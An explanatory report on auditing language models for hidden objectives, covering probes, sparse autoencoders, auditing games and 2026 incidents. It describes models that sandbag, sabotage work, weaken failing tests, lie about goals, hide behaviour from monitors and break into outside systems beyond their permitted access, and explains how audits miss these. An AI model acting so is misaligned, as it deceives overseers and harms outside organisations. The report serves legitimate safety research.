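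Total evaluation error measures only reliability, so it can't show whether the judges are right or reveal a coverage error. Checking the judges takes outside evidence such as human labels. As an example of a coverage error, Messing describes a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech and produces estimates that are precise but incomplete.

Averaging several graders' scores can improve accuracy when the graders make different mistakes. On Chatbot Arena, averaging raised agreement with human voters from 67.0 to 72.5 percent for one type of score. If three graders each catch 60 percent of bad transcripts and their misses are independent, together they catch about 94 percent. If they all miss the same transcripts, together they still catch only 60 percent. Graders probably miss the same transcripts when a hidden objective works through replies that each look harmless.

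### Probes

A grader that reads transcripts can detect only what appears in the text. If training has stored a hidden objective in the model's weights, auditors might find signs of it inside the model even when the model behaves well. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise some property, such as deception, in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

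The labelled examples are themselves a sample, and a probe can fail on inputs unlike them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes without very long prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. A simple linear probe missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long ones. It averages its scores over all tokens, so a short request has little effect when most of the prompt is harmless code. A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10 percent in short prompts and 88 percent in long ones.

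Training the flexible probe on long prompts reduced its misses on them to about 1 percent but made training 22 times as expensive. A new design that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 3 percent without training on long prompts. However, it missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had worked into a story. The team could fix the weakness on long prompts because it knew that users send them. Auditors looking for an unknown objective may not know which kinds of input to add.

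Probes for deception can also be unreliable on examples unlike those they were trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other sets of examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.874 when a simulated trader stood by a lie about insider trading, 0.706 on the trader's original report, and 0.606 when the model deliberately underperformed on a test.

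Probes trained on examples from the new sets scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information. The first probe had apparently learned cues specific to role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and also casts doubt on the existence of a universal deception detector. Matching the probe to the type of deception raised the score on one dataset from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. But to choose a matching probe, auditors have to know what kind of deception they are looking for.

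A grader with a high AUROC can still have low sensitivity. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a model reprocessed transcripts of Gemini agents, and a probe checked that model's activations for signs of falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2 percent of innocent turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. With a sensitivity of 18.9 percent, the upper bound from a clean audit would be more than five times as high as with perfect detection. Auditors who screened 100,000 innocent turns at the 1 percent setting would also have 1,000 false alarms to review.

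### Can a probe detect a denied goal?

Auditors would most like to ask a model whether it has a particular goal and be able to tell whether it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models that mention a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations on AI safety, in their private reasoning but deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

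Two kinds of probe and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. On the models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. The team concludes that detectors might still be one useful tool among several, but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 percent confidence.

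More varied training data has since improved the results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, most of them conversations in which a model answers a follow-up question truthfully or falsely. They tested the probes on seven of the institute's models and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. These figures are much more encouraging than the earlier ones, although AUROC isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold.

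Two details limit what an auditor can conclude from this success. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This comparison did about as well as their most powerful probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Their questions were about specific goals, so an auditor would already need to suspect the right goal.

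A model the researchers built shows that a probe can have a coverage problem too. When the model's system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users.

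One explanation is that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. Its denial would then not be the kind of lie the probe detects, even though the same model would still promote Bird Labs to the next enterprise customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probing a model while a harmful persona is inactive may find nothing. An audit without the enterprise prompt would therefore miss this objective whether it used a grader or a probe.

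### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, then to rebuild the activation from them. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

where x is the original activation, x̂ the rebuilt one, and S(f) a penalty for using many or strong features, with λ setting its weight. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "flattery". In principle, an auditor could find a feature related to a hidden objective without having thought of the objective beforehand.

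The features depend on the text that researchers use to collect activations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in that text, this kind of training can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. A secret geopolitical loyalty might therefore end up in the same feature as ordinary talk about diplomacy. Training can also easily miss rare features, because the error is averaged over many tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a million, ignoring it barely raises the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how an autoencoder may use many features to represent one common structure in fine detail instead of learning rare features.

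Different training runs also give different lists of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same model and data with different random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose regard such a list as a useful way to break activations down, but not as a complete inventory of what the model uses. More data helps, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features become reproducible, so a low training error is poor evidence that the list includes a rare objective.

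Even if the list includes a relevant feature, auditors normally notice it only when it becomes active, so they still have to run the model on a prompt that activates it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing two versions of a model can sometimes avoid this requirement. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it may change how a model processes text that has nothing to do with those examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their original versions on 10,000 samples of random web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

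difference at position j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Researchers translated the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning into words. They also added these differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model replied with something about coffee for cat lovers.

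An AI agent then tried to work out from these results what each model had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the models when it could ask them up to five questions, and for 82 percent when it could ask none. An agent without the results managed only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The method works without the trigger because the examples in narrow fine-tuning all share a subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever it is reading. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The trace is therefore probably a form of overfitting, which suggests it would be weaker after more varied training.

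Their other tests support this. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. When they mixed the narrow examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify what the examples were about. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour in ordinary training. An unintended objective from a company's normal training would be much closer to the broad case, where the method found little.

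Comparing the models' outputs works somewhat better in such mixtures. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look at the score that each model gives to every possible next token:

change in score = score after fine-tuning − score before

Kocher and colleagues record the tokens whose scores rise most at each point in a collection of texts, then count which ones appear most often. This can reveal a word that has become more likely but is still too unlikely for the model to write. In a model with 52 planted biases, which further training had taught it to hide, the list contained words related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" ranked high, and one planted bias was to add chocolate to recipes. But the researchers matched the words to biases they already knew, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" or "decimal" would still have to guess the bias.

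The texts the auditors used affected which biases they found. Ordinary web text revealed many, but only Spanish or multilingual text brought up the names of colours, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems revealed another bias, about writing probabilities as odds. Comparing models widens the sampling frame, since a text about baking may expose a bias about something else, but the results still depend on which texts auditors choose.

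Some apparent findings also have innocent explanations. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, conclude that comparing activations or outputs reveals a hidden behaviour only if it leaves some trace on ordinary text, and that control models without the behaviour can produce similar results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when researchers train a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on two models at once, a feature can seem to belong to only one of the models partly because of how they trained it.

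Researchers have also begun training models to describe activation differences in sentences, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) leaves fine-tuning with broad or unknown objectives to future work. All these comparisons require access to an earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have. They would also miss an objective that both versions share.

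### From a behaviour or feature to a goal

Even when a grader correctly flags a weakened test, or a probe correctly flags a false statement, concluding that the model has a hidden objective risks specification error, because neither tool measures goals. A probe also may not measure the property it is named for. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could distinguish which instructions a model had received even when its response stated nothing that could be true or false. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

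Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, separate strategic deception from other kinds, using a distinction from studies of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs strategically, because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model's deceptive behaviour could be of any of these three kinds.

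In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned this to conceal its bias, or just acquired a reflex to write critically about some nationalities. The summaries alone don't show which, but Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

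A model may also be playing a role. In one test, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. In another test, a prompt told Gemini it was the Chinese model Qwen, and Gemini maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think its belief may have changed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

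Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so anyone who knows two of them can often infer the third. When a hungry dog ignores a bowl, an observer can infer that it doesn't know there is food inside, because it clearly wants to eat. With a language model, auditors see the actions but are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations fit. The best remedy is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model had the suspected goal.

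Cooney and colleagues used this kind of evidence to check a model's beliefs. They trained one model to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing this. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used feminine word forms. The belief affected a task unrelated to the denial, which makes it less likely that the model had only memorised a reply to one question.

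Auditors could test the imagined coding assistant in the same way. The next table compares the goal of getting work accepted with a habit of weakening failing tests.

| Change to the scenario | A habit predicts | The goal predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer will run the original tests again | It still weakens the tests | It fixes the code or hides the fault in another way |
| The tests are locked, and the user relies on a written summary | It reports the failure | It plays the failure down |
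| The user will accept the work whatever the tests show | It still weakens the tests | It leaves the tests alone |

If the assistant repeatedly behaved as in the last column, a goal would become the better explanation, especially if it used several means to the same end. Internal evidence could strengthen the case. If auditors found a feature that was active in all three situations, and suppressing it stopped all the misconduct, they would have reason to think the actions had a common cause. They would still need to check that suppressing the feature hadn't simply made the assistant worse at programming.

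The absence of a lie is weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues point out that even an honest model could have a misaligned goal that it isn't aware enough of to report. A perfect lie detector would then classify its denial as honest. A detected lie also doesn't show that the model has a misaligned goal if it lied because a prompt told it to play a part.

Several goals can also predict the same actions. The assistant might want its work accepted, or it might want to please its user. These goals lead to different behaviour when a user would be pleased to hear about a fault but would then reject the code. If the auditors' sampling frame contains no such user, they can't tell the two goals apart, however well they measure the assistant's behaviour.

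## Do audits find objectives planted on purpose?

Auditors of real models have no known correct answer to check their findings against. Researchers can create one by training a chosen objective into a model, then ask people who don't know the objective to find it. In these blind tests, called auditing games, the planted objective serves as a benchmark, roughly as the official vaccination count did for the surveys of 2021. The games measure how often auditors succeed, at least with objectives like the planted one.

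### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits. They trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The planted objective was to score well with reward models, whatever the user wanted. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers invented about 52 flaws for the model to exploit. One was a supposed preference for Python variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use.

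*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training and largely repeats them. The model first read synthetic documents about the flaws. It was then trained on example answers that exploited them, followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, it was trained to keep its objective secret under hostile questioning. One of the invented flaws was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was itself part of pursuing high scores.

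Both teams left a few flaws out of the second stage. The replicated model exploited these too, although it had only read about them. This is good evidence of a goal, since a habit copied from examples would probably not extend to flaws without examples.

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through the API, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

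The successful teams could find the objective without guessing which situations would reveal it. The training data included documents about the flaws, so a search could lead to the right subject. Sparse autoencoders found features related to the objective that were active even during innocuous requests. Another technique worked because the secrecy training had covered only the assistant's side of a conversation. When researchers made the model write the user's next message, those messages sometimes revealed the objective. The fourth team would have had to notice odd habits in ordinary answers and work out what they had in common.

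This result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the fourth team had access to neither. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of only 37 percent, which would produce that result about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All the teams studied the same model, so adding many more teams would have revealed little about how well audits find other objectives. The training data would also be unlikely to contain documents describing an objective that arose by accident.

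The replication shows how much the success of an auditing technique can depend on the details of training. It used the open model Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the original, making the model write the user's message revealed information about the flaws in 1.2 percent of samples. Asking it to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits did so in 11.4 percent, so 25 samples gave a 95 percent chance of at least one revealing answer. Both techniques almost never worked on the replica. An autoencoder had a feature that became active when the replica exploited various flaws, but it also responded to chemistry and technology. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding this feature would have helped an auditor.

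### Replacing the teams with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An investigator agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to get stuck on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

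If the agents failed independently, at least one of ten would succeed 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The pooled rate is lower, which suggests that the agents often failed for the same reasons or that correct answers were lost in the pooling. Running more copies of one auditor therefore helps only to a limited extent, as does running more scenarios from one sampling frame.

Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced. A third agent designed tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The gap between 88 and 13 percent is partly because testing for a known behaviour is easier than discovering an unknown objective. Anthropic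 cautions that it had also used the original game to develop the investigator, so the investigator's success rates may be unrepresentative.

### Games with innocent models

The first game had only one model, so it couldn't show how often auditors would accuse an innocent model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team trained five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. A blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

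The red team tried to mislead the blue team in several ways. It trained a large model called Cedar to imitate a real, smaller model, so that Cedar's mistakes looked natural. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises that used tools, and only when the prompt indented the tool descriptions by the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed at full strength. The red team gave two benign models odd habits that might look suspicious, and padded a small benign model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a large model performing badly.

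The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It then had 80 more in which it could also train the models. The next table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
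| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", although Cedar was a sandbagger. In the second phase, it identified Cedar and cleared Maple but abandoned its correct answer on Oak. It therefore got two out of five right, while random guessing would have given two or three.

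Training did work well on the sandbaggers, and a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both. Later analysis suggests the blue team could have caught Oak this way, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises. Training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging didn't help, so auditors still needed an example from a task where it was. Models that weren't sandbagging at all sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

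The red team also trained the sandbaggers to underperform directly, without giving them a goal that underperforming would serve, so the models' reasoning didn't give them away as a scheming model's might. Taylor and colleagues add that ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. The game does show that experienced auditors can be confidently wrong, both when they clear a sandbagger and when they flag an innocent model. A test without innocent models could not have revealed the second kind of error.

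### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

*AuditBench* varies the planted behaviour much more than these games did. The next table groups its 14 behaviours by where they can appear.

| Where the behaviour can appear | Planted behaviours |
|---|---|
| Many ordinary conversations | Flattery; encouraging emotional attachment; subtle self-promotion; agreeing with users who are wrong; growing ever more enthusiastic |
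| Particular subjects | Withholding information that could harm animals; defending the dignity of objects; favouring Russia's interests; scepticism about specific AI laws; inventing citations on AI safety |
| Particular tasks or users | Faking solutions to impossible programming problems; writing reward functions with exploitable flaws; hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data; giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |

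Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then taught the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained them on suitable denials, and the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

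An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best of the 12 extra tools. With this tool, a second model writes up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the model under test continues them as plain text rather than as a conversation. Without the second model, the technique did no better than chat, partly because agents never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

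The best tool succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs on average, but its success depended heavily on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6 percent after the stricter one. Since there were equal numbers of all four kinds of model, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31 percent. A model trained on documents about itself will often write something similar when it continues plain text, so the tool partly recovers the training data. On models with conversation training and the stricter concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

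Agents often found evidence of a planted objective but failed to identify the objective. For a model trained to grow ever more enthusiastic, summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. For a model that faked programming solutions, an autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a tool helped the agent identify the objective. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder.

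A success rate on AuditBench is not quite the same as an audit's sensitivity, because a real auditor with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right, or whether any was. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors falsely accuse models that have none.

Later work has tried to make models report their own training. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. An agent with the add-on succeeded in 59 percent of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own best tool, which would leave the add-on almost no advantage.

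The add-on's results on the replica of the first game's model illustrate specification error. When the replica was asked 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 planted flaws with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, its answers never disclosed the objective behind all the flaws, which was to please reward models. An auditor would still have had to work out that objective from a list of odd habits.

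The add-on produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers on the two sandbagging models, compared with 15.8 percent on AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. The difference is useful, since earlier methods had found little, but a single claim would be weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

### The same models through two frames

AuditBench also allows a fairly direct comparison of two sampling frames. In one condition, the agent could only chat with the model, asking whatever it thought of. In another, it could also read 50 transcripts that Petri generated from its default seed instructions. Each behaviour had 64 runs per condition, 16 for each of its four models.

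| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The two methods have similar overall rates, but their rates for individual behaviours differ greatly. Petri's long conversations give a user time to insist on a mistake, while single questions only sometimes reveal that a model defers to such a user. Petri's default seeds focus on sabotage, so presumably few involve animals. A company that compared only the averages would learn almost nothing about which behaviours its chosen method would miss.

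The seeds' narrow coverage can't fully explain the animal result, because agents with the transcripts could still ask the model about animals but seldom did. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. The transcripts therefore affected what the agents looked for as well as the evidence they had. Selection may have contributed too, since the agents saw only the 50 highest-scoring transcripts out of about 318 per model, and a transcript in which the model politely declines to explain how to trap a fox might not score high enough to be included.

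These results suggest that auditors should investigate with each frame separately, then compare the findings. If one agent used only chat, another had Petri's transcripts, and their failures were independent, at least one would find the deference in about 74 percent of cases and the concern for animals in about 97 percent. The true figures would probably be somewhat lower, because agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things.

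### Three saboteurs who didn't hide

Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 relied partly on the company's own alignment audits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those audits would catch a model trying to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work and told it to sabotage tasks it was doing for Anthropic. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts and trained new models on what remained.

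Training produced three saboteur models. Two were trained on examples of subtle sabotage, and one of these was also trained on documents that gave Claude a motive by saying it had witnessed unethical behaviour at Anthropic. The third was trained on examples of doing as much damage as possible. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's internal work. On most other tasks, they did no more harm than the two benign models in the test. An audit whose sampling frame left out Anthropic's internal work would therefore have had little to find, except in some coding tasks.

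The team ran its usual audit, with about 700 seed instructions and 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a program that kept running out of memory while monitoring AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

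On its own, the auditing agent flagged only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It had found clear sabotage by the other two and almost always described it correctly in its notes on individual transcripts. But the overall reports omitted those cases, and the two models' average scores were no worse than the benign models'. This is processing error, in the terms used for the coding assistant, because the evidence was lost after grading.

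Averages can hide such cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The 21 raise the overall average by only 0.06 points, but anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will see them first. This is essentially how Bowman found most of the evidence.

The comparison was also harder than a real audit in one respect, because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and this general misbehaviour obscured the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues note that average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5.

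Other features made the test easier. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Even in that work, the two trained on subtle sabotage committed obvious sabotage in under 1 percent of real users' sessions. None of the three had learned to resist an audit, and some stated their aims outright. One saboteur's private reasoning mentioned its "actual hidden goal" and raised the possibilities that the situation was a test and that behaving well in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused the harmful request in that transcript, and only its visible reasoning revealed the hidden goal.

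The result supports only the claim that Anthropic's audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly. A model that only made its work slightly worse might never produce an incriminating transcript. Auditors would have to measure its average performance instead, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do this effectively.

### Do the success rates carry over?

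Planted objectives are themselves a sample, and not a representative one. The target population would be all the hidden objectives that a company's training might produce. The frame contains only those that researchers can think of, describe and train into a model within a few months. For any mix of objectives, an audit's overall success rate is a weighted average:

overall success rate = Σ (share of objectives of kind k × success rate for kind k)

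In AuditBench, the best tool's success rate depends heavily on the mix of models tested. With equal numbers of all four kinds of model, it succeeds in 58 percent of runs. If all the objectives resembled those planted with documents, it would succeed in about 85 percent of runs, and if all resembled those planted with conversations, in about 31 percent. Nobody knows which mix would represent objectives that arise by accident, and some of these may resemble neither kind.

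Planted objectives could be easier to find than real ones, partly because narrow training leaves traces, which Sheshadri and colleagues name as a limitation of their own models. Someone also had to write a short description of each planted objective, and a grader can check a guess against it. A real objective might be a vague preference that no sentence describes well.

But planted objectives could also be harder to find than ones that arise in a company's ordinary training, because researchers often train their models specifically to defeat the methods they want to test. A model that picked up its objective in ordinary training might hide it clumsily or admit it when asked. Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging models that reason about their strategy could be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak, or harder if they adapt to the auditors' methods. The direction of the bias is therefore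 uncertain, and subtracting a fixed amount from the success rates would not correct it.

Several later papers report that how researchers build their test models affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability findings on such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were made. It proposes checking whether a model's internal activity still looks natural after an objective is planted. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that an earlier method for making models describe their training was fragile on models trained differently from the ones it had learned on. Blending the weights of existing models to create more varied training examples raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

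Success also depends on what auditors know beforehand. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a test in which auditors of a model with a planted loyalty get one of five levels of information, from the bare fact that models can have hidden objectives to nearly everything about this one. At the highest level, the researchers also replace the person or group the model is loyal to with four others, to check that the auditors aren't just provoking favouritism towards anyone they name. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, which put him well above the lowest level, while auditors of a new model usually start near it.

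One way to reduce the dependence on planted objectives is to test methods on unwanted behaviours that arose without anyone planting them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this after first trying their method on planted behaviours. They train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure

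recovered share = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly, so its recovered share should be higher. This comparison works only if the fraction of weights trained is large enough for some models to learn the behaviour but small enough that not all of them do.

In the tests with planted behaviours, five models misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers to each, couldn't distinguish these models from normal ones. Training 5 percent of the weights did distinguish them, although the training examples never mentioned the absence of review. The auditors could therefore leave the trigger out of their sampling frame, but they still had to suspect the right behaviour.

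For behaviours nobody had planted, Kane and colleagues used the results of another team's large automated search for revealing prompts. That team had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the weights in a small add-on to the model, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

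This agreement is encouraging, although Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The correct answers are also less certain than in an auditing game. The search may have missed prompts that would make Qwen lash out, and if so, the method missed that behaviour too, even though it appeared to succeed.

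## What have audits of real models missed?

Nobody has planted an objective in a real model, so its auditors learn what they missed only if the behavior comes to light some other way. In 2026 this happened several times during cybersecurity tests, which were meant to measure what models can do but put them in situations that alignment audits had left out.

### Four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test transcripts for similar conduct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each incident, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. The model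 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same, after trying eight times to abandon the task with a command that didn't work.

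Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be low in the system card for Mythos 5 ("very low" in another copy of the card). After the incidents, it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had found milder forms of the same behaviour, but not how far a model would take it. Earlier system cards described models that took reckless steps to finish a task or talked themselves into something they had called unethical.

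One pre-release result hinted at what the audit missed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

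The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, that is, for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8. The original tests may have underestimated the difference because they contained few situations where it mattered.

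### A combination nobody had tested

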